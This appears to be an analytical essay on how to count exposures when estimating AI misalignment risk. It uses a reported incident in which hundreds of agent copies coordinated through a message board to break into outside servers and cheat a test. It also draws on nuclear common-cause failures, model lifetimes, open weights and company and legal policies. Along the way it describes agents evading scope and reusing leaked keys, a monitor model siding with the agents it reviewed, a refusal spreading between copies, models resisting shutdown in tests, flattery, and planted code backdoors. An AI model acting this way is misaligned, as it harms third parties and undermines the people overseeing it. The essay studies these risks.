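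The trigger was largely the same for all of them. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. They make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board if OpenAI let them work longer.

The attackers also mostly shared the same disposition, since about 95% of them were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. In training, the research model had sometimes earned rewards after probing systems outside its task. OpenAI later reviewed one training run and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply.

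The best evidence that the tendency was in the weights is that agents set up message boards again after OpenAI removed the messages. Agents had used the same service as a message board since May. On 6 July, after an earlier break-in, OpenAI replaced the service with a fresh copy, which wiped the board. By the evening of 8 July, agents in the new runs had set up two more, and the agent that started the main one didn't know about the other.

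Behaviour then spread from agent to agent. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and another reproduced it. METR followed the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined the attack. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised it as out of scope and unethical. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and were generally inclined to help their peers.

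The group also did things that one agent couldn't have done. One agent became a coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test but would give the rest useful information. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached even with a very long run, though METR couldn't easily tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

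The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had obtained the answer in the wrong way. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting answers they had worked out within hours of setting up the board. Hundreds of copies spent days on a problem that didn't exist, and running so many copies didn't correct the error.

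### One exposure or 1,200?

Counting attacks gives one, counting attackers gives 700, and counting agents on the board gives 1,200. The choice greatly changes the measured rate. OpenAI withheld the exact number of runs, but if it was 20,000, counting one attack would give 50 incidents per million runs, close to the 43 per million in Anthropic's July review. Counting every attacker would give 35,000 per million.

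Survey statisticians face the same problem when they interview several people from one household, whose answers tend to resemble each other. They use a correlation ρ, which is 0 if members of a group are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they all give the same answer. A group of m members is then worth about

m ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent observations.

| Correlation ρ | What 1,200 agents are worth |
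|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 independent runs |
| 0.01 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

Nobody has published an estimate of ρ for agents, and it can't be estimated from a single batch. I would put these 1,200 near the bottom of the table, since more than 90% of the established agents on the board made the same choice within hours. Even a small correlation makes a test much weaker. If 1,200 clean runs were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.25% by the 3/n rule, but with ρ at 0.01 it is about 3%.

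The size of the batch still matters, because each extra agent is another chance for a board to be started. But this batch had tens of thousands of agents, and two boards appeared within hours of each other, so a batch half the size would probably have produced one too. If so, the number of agents had little effect on whether the trouble started but a large effect on how far it went. I would record the batch as one exposure and use the number of agents as a measure of how bad the outcome could get.

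OpenAI reports preliminary experiments in which the tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and system prompt that customers get. For independent slips, that would cut the risk by nearly the same factor. It helps much less with a shared disposition in a large fleet. If r falls from one in a million to one in 100 million, the example developer's yearly risk falls only from 0.1% to 0.093%, because 262.8 million hours are still plenty for the disposition to appear. But the first incident would come after about 139 days on average instead of 33 hours, which gives the developer time to find the problem in some other way.

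A shared disposition does have one advantage for the developer, because catching one copy reveals the problem in all of them. Catching a random slip gives no such protection against the next one. If each harmful attempt has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 50% chance of getting caught, and the developer withdraws the model after the first catch, the chance that a catastrophe comes first is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%. That cuts the 0.1% to 0.002%.

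This depends on the developer responding properly to what it catches. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognize the significance of the agents' communication at the time. Anthropic argues that a model would have to misbehave many times to succeed, and that Anthropic would notice at least once. thezvi makes a related criticism of this argument, saying that companies already detect and tolerate some misalignment, so the dangerous kind might not stand out.

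### Misalignment that spreads during use

The shared model treats the disposition as fixed when the developer finishes training. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that this is a mistake, which companies make when they rely on pre-release alignment tests. A model could start out with mostly benign motivations but adopt a harmful goal on rare inputs that the tests didn't include, and that goal could then spread from one copy to others. Redwood considers this the most plausible way for current models to become consistently hostile to their developers, though it thinks that is quite unlikely for now.

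A copy can influence the others without changing the weights. It can leave text in a shared codebase, and other copies that read the text may continue its behaviour. It can post on the internet, as xAI's chatbot Grok did when it often called itself MechaHitler on X. A more capable copy might start an unmonitored process inside the company, then tamper with the memory files and system prompts that other copies read, or with the servers those copies run on.

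Redwood expects ambitious long-term goals to be especially likely to spread, because a copy with such a goal has a reason to recruit others to it. It also argues that spread may require less ability than deceiving the developer throughout training. A model that acquires such goals only during use has none to hide while it is being trained and audited.

If Redwood is right, the number of hours matters again. Suppose that in one agent-hour in 100 billion, a copy develops a harmful goal that then spreads to the whole fleet. Over the example developer's year, that adds 0.26% to the risk, more than the entire 0.1% from its weights.

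Anthropic's August 2026 report includes a harmless version of this, in which agents kept copying a refusal from a shared notebook for three days. The refusal spread through the notebook without any change to the weights, so an audit that ran the model without the notebook would probably have missed it. A count of incidents could include the refusal once or include every copy. If the example developer's whole fleet read the same notebook, three days of running would total 2.2 million agent-hours.

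Material that agents leave behind can also reach a different model. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running on another internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the shared package service, and used them to regain administrator access. Treating the two models as separate draws would miss this connection.

Redwood checked several companies' reports and found an explicit discussion of this risk only in Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3.1, xAI's on Grok 4.1, OpenAI's on GPT-5.5 and Meta's on Muse Spark don't cover it, although Redwood thinks Meta's does notably better than the other three on loss of control in general.

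Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview estimates separately how likely the model is to attempt harm and how likely an attempt is to succeed. Anthropic accepts that misalignment could appear only in some contexts, but sees no reason to expect such misalignment to be coherent, strategic or covert. Its main concern is a context that reliably brings out a harmful action and also happens to offer a good opportunity for one, which it considers rare but possible. The report then discusses what limits the spread of context-dependent misalignment and of complex plans. According to Redwood, a key argument there is that the model isn't careful or strategic enough to plan covertly for long without somebody noticing.

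Redwood largely agrees with that, but notes that Anthropic doesn't return to the subject in its overall risk assessment. It also expects the argument to stop holding soon, as models get better at planning and stealth. It suggests that Anthropic add spread between copies as a separate pathway, since the existing pathway for rogue internal copies doesn't cover misalignment that spreads through ordinary shared files. It also suggests assessing whether the model's motivations stay stable during use.

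Anthropic could reply that its earlier models were heavily used and nothing like this happened. It already makes a similar argument about hidden goals, saying it would expect to have seen warning signs if any earlier model had been pursuing them. This reasoning follows the shared model, in which a great many hours with no sign of trouble are strong evidence against a disposition. Anthropic gives the argument less weight than before because ability rose more from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview than in earlier jumps. Redwood adds that rising ability is what would make spread possible, so the absence of past cases is weak evidence about the next model.

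Another possible reply is that a copy wouldn't choose its moment, so early attempts would mostly fail and somebody would notice them. Redwood doubts this because a misaligned copy without a good opportunity might not try at all, which could concentrate attempts where they are most likely to work. The July attack partly fits that worry. Agents on the board took up many projects, and hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face only after one had shown there was a way in.

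### Counting Fukushima

The nuclear industry has dealt for decades with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several machines that are supposed to back each other up.

Suppose a reactor needs one of its two emergency generators, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 emergencies. Now suppose a tenth of each generator's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as a flood or a bad batch of fuel. Both then fail about once in 1,000 emergencies. A third generator of the same kind would cut the chance of total failure to one in a million if failures were independent, but with shared causes the chance would stay at about one in 1,000. Safety engineers call the shared fraction, here 0.1, the beta factor.

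In March 2011, an earthquake cut the power lines to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its emergency generators. The three reactors that had been running melted down within days of each other. Units 5 and 6 stayed safe because an air-cooled generator at Unit 6, which differed from the others, survived.

The world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 reactor-years by then. The best-known meltdowns, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, can be counted as three accidents or as five melted reactors.

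| Count | Events | Observed rate | 95% range | Chance of at least one in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 1 per 4,800 reactor-years | 1 per 1,700 to 1 per 23,000 | 60% |
| Fukushima as three meltdowns | 5 | 1 per 2,900 reactor-years | 1 per 1,200 to 1 per 8,900 | 78% |

(The last column assumes 440 reactors running for ten years.)

In *How Safe Is Nuclear Power?* (2016), Thomas Rose and Trevor Sweeting estimated one core-melt accident per 3,704 reactor-years, which falls between the two. At that rate, the same fleet would have about 1.2 accidents in a decade. The estimated rate depends on which accidents an analyst includes and how they count Fukushima.

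Fukushima counts as one accident when estimating the chance of another, because its three meltdowns had one cause. The 78% is too high because it treats them as three independent accidents. Counting three also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, so the 95% range in the second row is too narrow. All three meltdowns do count when estimating the expected number of melted reactors. Similarly, for agents, the July attack counts once towards the chance of another attack, but the 700 attackers matter for the scale of the damage.

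The two nuclear rates differ by a factor of only 1.7, much less than the statistical uncertainty in either. For agents, the equivalent choice changed the rate by a factor of 700, because a power plant has a few reactors, while a developer can start tens of thousands of copies in an afternoon.

The generators also illustrate a risk of using copies of a model to monitor each other. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts from July, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR saw no specific case of Sol misleading the investigators, but couldn't rule it out. A monitor built on a different model would be more like the generator at Unit 6. But Sol was a different model from the one that made up 95% of the attackers, and some copies of Sol still joined in.

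## When does an exposure end?

People use a model for months or years after its release. A count of releases gives a model that ran for three months the same weight as one that ran for three years. If danger accumulates for as long as a model is in use, as state hazard does in Gan's equation, a developer also needs to know how long each model stays in service.

### Model-years

Once releases and retirements settle into a steady pattern, the number of models in service equals the release rate times the service life, a relationship known as Little's law. A developer that releases 4 models a year has 4 in service if it keeps each for one year, and 12 if it keeps each for three years.

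Suppose a developer releases 4 models a year, evenly spaced, for 5 years. It makes 20 releases, regardless of when it retires the models. If it retires each model after a year, the total time in service by the end of the 5 years is 18 model-years, because 16 models have served a full year each and the latest four have served 2 years between them. If it never retires a model, the 20 models have been in service for an average of 2.5 years, for a total of 50 model-years.

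| Year | Model-years added, retiring after one year | Model-years added, never retiring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 4 | 18 |
| Total | 18 | 50 |

(All figures are illustrations.)

Without retirement, exposure in the fifth year is nine times that in the first, even though the developer releases models at the same pace throughout. At a hazard of 0.01% per model-month, the five-year risk is 2.1% with retirement and 5.8% without.

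Counting an exposure until the model is retired treats every month in service as a new chance of harm. But if a harmful disposition would show up within days in a large fleet, the retirement date hardly changes the total risk unless later years bring something new, such as different tools, different users or weaker monitoring.

### Retirement dates at Anthropic and OpenAI

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, 18 Claude models were running at the end of November 2026 on the company's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Two of them were already due for retirement. The seven most recently retired models had lasted between 12 and 25 months, and about 15 months on average, measured from the date in each model's name. Anthropic says on a help page that it has deprecated most models around a year after release. This is consistent with those lifetimes,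 since the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it shuts down a deprecated model.

The number of models in service is growing despite regular retirements. According to the same schedule, Anthropic had 10 models in service at the start of 2026, then added 16 and retired 8 over the next eleven months, leaving 18. At that release rate and 15 months of service each, the formula gives about 22, so the number would keep rising for a while even if the release rate stayed the same. Some of the 18 models share weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do, and if the two later Fable and Mythos pairs do too, there are 15 sets of weights.

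Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists 19 Claude models, from Claude 1 to Sonnet 4.6. Only four of them were still running on the API by the end of November. The company had released 14 more models by then, for a total of 33, so a cumulative count of releases would be nearly twice the number in service.

OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires retiring it sooner, and some of its models stay in service much longer than Anthropic's.

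| Model | Date in the model's name | Leaves the API | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | January 2027 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 2024 | April 2026 | 25 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | December 2026 | 16 |
| o3 | April 2025 | December 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | January 2027 | 21 |
| GPT-4o (oldest version still running) | August 2024 | January 2027 | 29 |

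OpenAI also releases models quickly. endoflife.date, a site that tracks software support, lists five OpenAI language models released between 29 September and 17 November 2026. If OpenAI kept up that pace and each model lasted 16 months, it would have about 50 in service at once. But seven weeks is a short window, and starting it on a release date overstates the pace.

A model can also leave one product and stay in another. GPT-5.5 was due to leave ChatGPT on 14 October 2026, but it has no shutdown date on the API. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back because some paying users wanted more time to move their work (OpenAI, 2026). GPT-4o left ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, eleven months before its API shutdown date.

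By GPT-4o's last month, Tech Digest reports, only 0.1% of daily users still relied on it. Counting model-months gives it the same weight for that month as the model nearly everyone else was using, while counting hours of use gives it almost none. Neither is quite right. In a service with 100 million daily users, 0.1% is 100,000 people, which is plenty for a disposition to show.

VentureBeat reports the view that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of a problem, because the model catered to people's preferences so well that they resisted its retirement. In April 2025, OpenAI had to undo an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. If users like the trait that worries a developer, models with that trait may stay in service longest.

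### Retired models that can still run

A model can keep running after it is retired from an API. Amazon's Bedrock and Google's managed Claude service follow their own retirement schedules. Claude Opus 3 retired in January 2026, but Anthropic still offers it to all paying subscribers of its chat app, and on the API by request. OpenAI may let some customers buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Claude Gov is not on Anthropic's public schedule, so outsiders can't tell from Sonnet 4.5's retirement when the government variant built on it will stop running.

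Anthropic has also promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) said this went further than anything he had seen at other AI labs.

A stored model adds no misalignment risk of its own until somebody runs it. But its weights could still be stolen, which could turn a closed model into one that nobody can retire. As of February, Anthropic's protections for its strongest models' weights were not meant to stop state attackers using new methods, or insiders with lasting access. Under the promise to keep weights, the number of sets of weights to protect can only grow.

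Anthropic retires models to free up capacity for new ones, but hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes the company's explanation that the cost and complexity of serving models grow roughly in line with their number. Service life therefore depends largely on the price of computing. If that price falls far enough, the developer with 18 model-years could move towards 50 without making any decision about risk.

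### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer retire the model, because anyone with a copy can keep running it, with or without modifications.

Download counts don't measure how many models are in use, because one download may serve thousands of agents or sit untouched on a disk. Derived models are also hard to count. Domingues and colleagues made at least 104 fine-tuned variants for a single benchmark. Researchers can make them in private, and they would not appear on any developer's release page.

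Suppose a developer publishes one model, and other people fine-tune it into 100 variants that all see real use. With a redraw probability of 0.1 and a hazard of 0.1% per draw, the variants add 10 draws to the original, and the risk rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Most real variants get little use, so the true increase would probably be smaller, but the developer could not find out by how much. At OpenAI, by contrast, shutting down a base model also ends its fine-tuned versions.

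Open weights also remove the main advantage of a shared disposition, which is that catching one copy lets the developer withdraw them all. In the earlier example, withdrawal after the first catch kept the chance of a catastrophe to about 2%. If nobody can withdraw the model, the same 1% chance per harmful attempt gives a 63% chance of a catastrophe over 100 attempts.

Open models usually trail the best closed ones in ability, which gives people time to study and prepare for a given level of capability before anyone can download it. The lag delays the exposure but doesn't shorten it. If open models are a year behind and closed models reach an ability at the start of a five-year period, anyone can still download a model with that ability for four of those years.

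### The exposure scalar

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put a number on the difference that release conditions make. Their model covers misuse of AI for hacking. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then compare the total with and without AI. They then adjust for how people get access to the model:

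harm under a release condition = s × harm under public API access

The exposure scalar s is 1 for a public API. It is a relative measure and can exceed 1, which it does for open weights, because people can copy the model, fine-tune it, strip out its safety training and build it into automated tools. For conditions other than the reference, Anterola and colleagues break the scalar down as

s = A × C × T × D + L

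where A is how many of the relevant attackers get access, C is how much of the model's capability they keep, T is how much they can use it, D is how often the developer fails to detect them and L is leakage, such as theft of the weights.

| Release condition | Scalar for hacking misuse | What changes for misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2.00 | No recall or central monitoring, but less access to a developer's own systems |
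| Public API | 1.00 | Little, as the reference point |
| API with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | Filters that look for harmful requests do little about a model acting on its own |
| API for vetted users | 0.001 to 0.09 | Vetted users may give a model more access than the public does |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Possibly the highest of all, per hour |

With these scalars, the extra expected harm from a model as capable as Mythos Preview is $67.9 billion a year under a public API, $135.8 billion with open weights and about $0.3 billion with vetted users. Anterola and colleagues call the scalars uncited priors and the whole calculation an illustration, so the 2.00 is a guess that open weights are worse and can't be used to estimate how much worse.

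Vetting keeps most criminals away from a model, so the guessed scalar for low-skill attackers falls to a thousandth. But a misaligned model can do harm without a criminal's help, and it could do more when an honest partner lets it work on critical software than when a stranger uses it through a chat window. The misalignment scalar for internal use also can't be close to zero, since Anthropic expects a substantial fraction of sabotage risk to come from internal use.

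Two of the factors carry over fairly well. Throughput becomes the number of agent-hours, and detection failure becomes the share of misaligned actions that nobody notices, which is probably high when strangers run a model on their own machines. Weighting exposures by the conditions of use also makes sense, but the weights have to come from another source.

The scalar compares annual figures, so it leaves out duration. A closed model with a scalar of 1 accumulates 1.25 weighted model-years over 15 months of service. An open model with a scalar of 2.00 accumulates 10 in five years, eight times as much, and the gap widens every year. Most of that gap comes from the open model having no retirement date rather than from its higher scalar.

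### Does an old model become safer?

The count of 50 model-years gives a four-year-old model the same weight as a new one, which probably overstates the risk from old models. Anterola and colleagues cite a test in which agents attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, averaged 22 and completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. An attack by an old model will probably fail against defenders who use new ones.

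Anthropic used a similar argument in February for many of its older models. It judged them so much weaker than Opus 4.6 that they would be of little concern even if they had dangerous goals. It also reported that its past models had not changed their behaviour in major, safety-relevant ways between internal testing and high-stakes outside use, which supports the assumption that the hazard stays steady or falls as the record lengthens.

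When a new model overtakes an old one, the old model makes up a smaller share of the total risk, but it can still do whatever it could do before. Its hazard falls only if defences improve or people take away its access. The argument that an old model is too weak to pose much risk works for Claude 2 in 2026, but it may not work for Mythos 5 in 2030, because a model that can break into real systems doesn't lose that ability with age.

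An old model can become more capable. In the same network test, raising an agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. As computing gets cheaper, people can afford to run the same weights for longer. Better agent software and new tools can improve performance too. If the weights are open, users can also remove safeguards that the developer tested as part of the model.

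Monitoring may also weaken once most users have left a model, because few researchers will spend their time on it. In February, Anthropic did not monitor how customers used Claude Gov, and it had not evaluated the alignment of other fine-tuned models, which were generally little used.

The effect on the example is easiest to see by letting a model's weight change with its age.

| How a model's weight changes | Weighted total, retiring after one year | Weighted total, never retiring |
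|---|---|---|
| Halves every six months | 10 | 12 |
| Halves every year | 13 | 21 |
| Halves every two years | 15 | 30 |
| Stays the same | 18 | 50 |
| Doubles every two years | 21 | 97 |

(All figures are illustrations, in model-years of a new model.)

If the weight halves every year, keeping models forever adds only 8 model-years to the 13. The yearly addition levels off and never exceeds 5.8, however many old models stay in service. If the weight instead rises over time, retiring models becomes the most important thing the developer can do.

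For closed models, the weight seems more likely to fall with age, because users move to newer models, as they did with GPT-4o, and the developer still controls the tools and can monitor use. For open weights, the number of hours probably falls with age while the hazard per hour may rise, so their product could rise or fall. Nobody has published a measurement of either trend for misalignment.

### Replacing an old model

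Retirement mostly moves work from one model to another. Anthropic recommends a replacement for each model it retires, and for Opus 4.5 it recommends Opus 5.5. When Opus 4.5 is retired on 22 January 2027, its users' agent-hours will continue on Opus 5.5, which will have been on sale for four months. The retirement lowers a count of model-months by one a month but doesn't lower a count of agent-hours.

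If the danger lies mainly in dispositions, switching from an old model to a new one could raise the risk. The old model has more than a year of public use behind it, while the new one is a new draw with a shorter record and greater ability. On the other hand, developers have been getting better at alignment training, and running fewer models leaves more attention for each. Safety researchers also can no longer compare a retired model with its successors.

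Retiring a model may itself be risky. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* notes that Anthropic decided to keep model weights partly because of the safety risk from models that had tried to avoid shutdown in tests. In the five-year example, a developer that retires each model after a year creates 16 occasions for such behavior, compared with none if it never retires a model. Keeping the weights might make retirement less threatening to a model that cares about its survival, though that depends on whether the model believes the promise to keep them and values having a copy in storage.

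### What a model leaves behind

A model could cause harm after it is retired. Of Anthropic's eight pathways, a hidden weakness in code is the clearest case, because a model would plant it for a more capable successor to find. That exposure lasts as long as the code is in use. If a model serves for one year and its code stays in use for four more, a count of model-years includes only one of the five years of exposure.

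Poisoned training data would cause harm through the successor model trained on it. Anthropic thinks poisoning a successor would take far more data than one conversation produces, and in February its filters covered much but not all of its training data. Delay may help the developer, since the poisoned successor would have to pass audits that Anthropic expects to be stronger than today's. With a code backdoor, delay also helps the attacker, because the model that eventually uses it will be more capable.

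Ordinary work has lasting effects too. Anthropic uses some internal models only to produce training data or to score answers during reinforcement learning, so they shape later models without any customer using them. In February, Opus 4.5 was also checking code changes for Anthropic's shared codebases, and it and earlier models had helped run and score the alignment audit of Opus 4.6. Anthropic trusts these models mainly because people reviewed their output for dozens of hours. If Opus 4.5 had a blind spot that the reviewers missed, the code it passed and the conclusions about its successor would remain after January 2027.

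Something similar has already happened on a small scale at OpenAI, where agents running on one model used keys that agents running on another model had left behind.

A developer could count all later harm in the month when the model acted. The hazard for a month would then include the chance that something the model planted that month causes damage years afterwards, and a model would add no new exposure once it stopped running. But nobody could call a month clean when it ended. The January 2026 break-in, for example, came to light only in August. If a developer learns that a retired model had a harmful disposition, the developer will need old transcripts to trace what the model wrote, and can use the preserved weights to test the model again with better tools.

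## What do company policies and laws count?

The main company policies and laws on advanced AI set the occasions on which a developer has to reassess its risk, and each set of occasions is in effect a way of counting exposures. They don't require a developer to add up hazards over a year. Companies wrote their rules first. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company policies as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

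### From compute to the calendar

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy originally required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after three months of accumulated improvements made to a model after pretraining. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better training methods, so three times the computing power with methods three times as efficient is a ninefold increase. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the three months to six. Anthropic (2026) explains that its most recent evaluations had finished three days late and that a longer interval would avoid rushed testing.

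Neither trigger depended on a release or a new name. Developers also reach the compute trigger more often when development speeds up. Anthropic's current policy uses a ninefold rise in effective compute a year as an example of baseline progress. At that pace, a developer would reach the fourfold trigger about 1.6 times a year. At twice that rate of progress, an 81-fold rise a year, it would reach the trigger about 3.2 times. The compute trigger comes close to counting step hazard, since the number of assessments rises with the amount of progress.

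For a while, Anthropic also counted by model. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy introduced Risk Reports covering the whole company.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, commits the company to a Risk Report every three to six months, not with each release. That makes two to four reports a year whether a developer releases 8 models or 16. Each report covers every model on public release on its coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. At a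 minimum, this includes any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For the wider February report, Anthropic considered all its models, including those it ran only internally.

Anthropic must produce an analysis between reports in two cases. The first is when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. The second is when the risks of an internal model significantly exceed those of every model analysed in public, and in this case Anthropic has 30 days to publish.

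The first event is about capability and the second is about risk. An update that left a public model no more capable but gave it a worse disposition would not trigger an early analysis, so it would not be covered until the next Risk Report. If Anthropic had made such an update on 16 July 2026, one day after the August report's coverage date, the next report would not have been due until 14 February 2027, almost seven months later.

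The 30 days for an internal model run from the day Anthropic determines that the risk is significantly higher, not from the model's first day of use, so a slow assessment also delays the deadline. Anthropic must always compare the model with ones it has analysed publicly. If it built five internal models, each slightly riskier than the last, it would have to compare the fifth with the last published analysis, so the small increases would add up. The comparison is weaker for public models because a system card can serve as the published analysis. A series of slightly riskier releases, each with its own card, could keep moving the baseline without ever triggering an early analysis.

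"Significantly" has no numerical definition. thezvi takes such rules seriously but no longer literally. If a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, he would expect Anthropic or its rivals to change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. If a model was obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, he would expect them to treat it as if it were above. An outsider can't reproduce a count that depends on such judgments, even after reading the whole policy.

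### The two covered models of August 2026

Anthropic used its full 30-day allowance for the August report. The report's main argument about misalignment concerns harm from two "covered models": Mythos 5, the most capable model that customers could use, and Model 2, a stronger model that Anthropic keeps for itself. Anthropic's argument that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to plan or act against its oversight without leaving evidence, is about these two models.

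The argument about Mythos 5's disposition also applies to Fable 5, which has the same weights. Model 1, the other internal model in the report, is not a covered model, and neither are older public models such as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic may analyse similar models together under the policy if it justifies the grouping.

Anthropic uses its older models mainly as evidence about the covered ones. It assumes that the two groups behave similarly because it trained them in similar ways. It has seen no severe misalignment that shows up across many situations in the older models, and would expect to have noticed it. Anthropic takes this as a reason to think the new models don't have it either.

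Covering only the most capable models makes sense if they carry nearly all the risk, but the combined risk from older models can still matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has two covered models with a risk of 0.1% each and 12 older models with a risk of 0.01% each. If the risks are independent, the older models raise the total from 0.2% to about 0.32%. If the older models share the covered models' dispositions, they add less.

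The August analysis also covers only models that exist now. It includes the ways a present model could make a future one misaligned, but thezvi would have liked it to project the risk from future models as well. Most of the next generation's step hazard is not counted until Anthropic has trained those models.

A later model's risk assessment can still rely on the report. Fable 5.1, a point release, has its own system card, but the card bases part of its misalignment risk assessment on the August report, which predates the model. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) also set conditions for extending its analysis to later models, and it left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's public use so that the analysis would transfer more easily.

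### When a changed model counts as new

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release. It covers an incremental update only if the update brings an unexpectedly significant increase in capability. It also covers a significant change in the conditions of use, such as publishing a model's weights or letting customers fine-tune it, if the existing assessment no longer reasonably applies. OpenAI may therefore have to reassess a model whose weights have not changed. This fits the earlier point that the same disposition can do more harm when it has more opportunities.

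Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was at first similar to Anthropic's policy. The first version, from May 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the September 2025 version, the company assesses a new frontier model at its first external deployment. It assesses later versions of the model if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and it stops when it retires the model or deploys a more capable one. An old model that customers still use after its successor arrives therefore no longer calls for reassessment.

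European law has the broadest definition of a single model. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission explains that a model's life cycle begins with its large pretraining run, and that nothing the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, makes it a new model. Under this definition, OpenAI's versions of GPT-4o are all one model if they came from one pretraining run, and any later product built on that run is the same model too, even if it has a different name.

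The European Commission uses a rule of thumb to decide which company is responsible for a modified model. An outside company becomes the provider of a new model if its modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning takes. The experiments on emergent misalignment changed models' behaviour with tiny add-ons, so a developer could not use this threshold to tell whether a model's dispositions had changed.

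A company may have to assess a model more than once even if all its versions count as one model. Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and signatories write a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. They update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident, has materially undermined their case for the model's safety. If they make such a change deliberately, they must update the report before releasing the changed model. For their most capable models, signatories also update the report at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities (roughly, its dispositions) and affordances (roughly, its opportunities) are unchanged, or they will release a more capable model in less than a month. The duties are lighter for a model that is similarly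 safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the full process.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A hypothetical model with 8 × 10^25 operations in its first training run and 3 × 10^25 in later training would exceed the threshold, although neither part would alone. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The legislature did not specify how much modification is substantial. Large developers have to explain in their own published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so two companies could treat the same update differently and both comply. New York's RAISE Act, after amendments in 2026, largely follows SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

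### Use inside the company

OpenAI's 2025 framework also covers significant agents that the company uses only internally, if they substantially advance the capability frontier. Once a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's critical capability levels, the company reviews the safety case before release. In September 2025, it extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployments of models that can do advanced AI research.

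The EU AI Act's duties depend on whether a company has placed a model on the market. Research and testing before that point are generally outside the Act. A provider's own model is also exempt if the provider uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. It is therefore debatable whether a model like Model 2 is exempt. A model that writes much of the code behind a product on sale in Europe could well be essential to it, while one that only runs research experiments may not be.

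Californian law requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party. Internal use therefore never triggers a report, but a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets out in writing. The developer only has to summarise assessments that exist. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot use them to count internal models.

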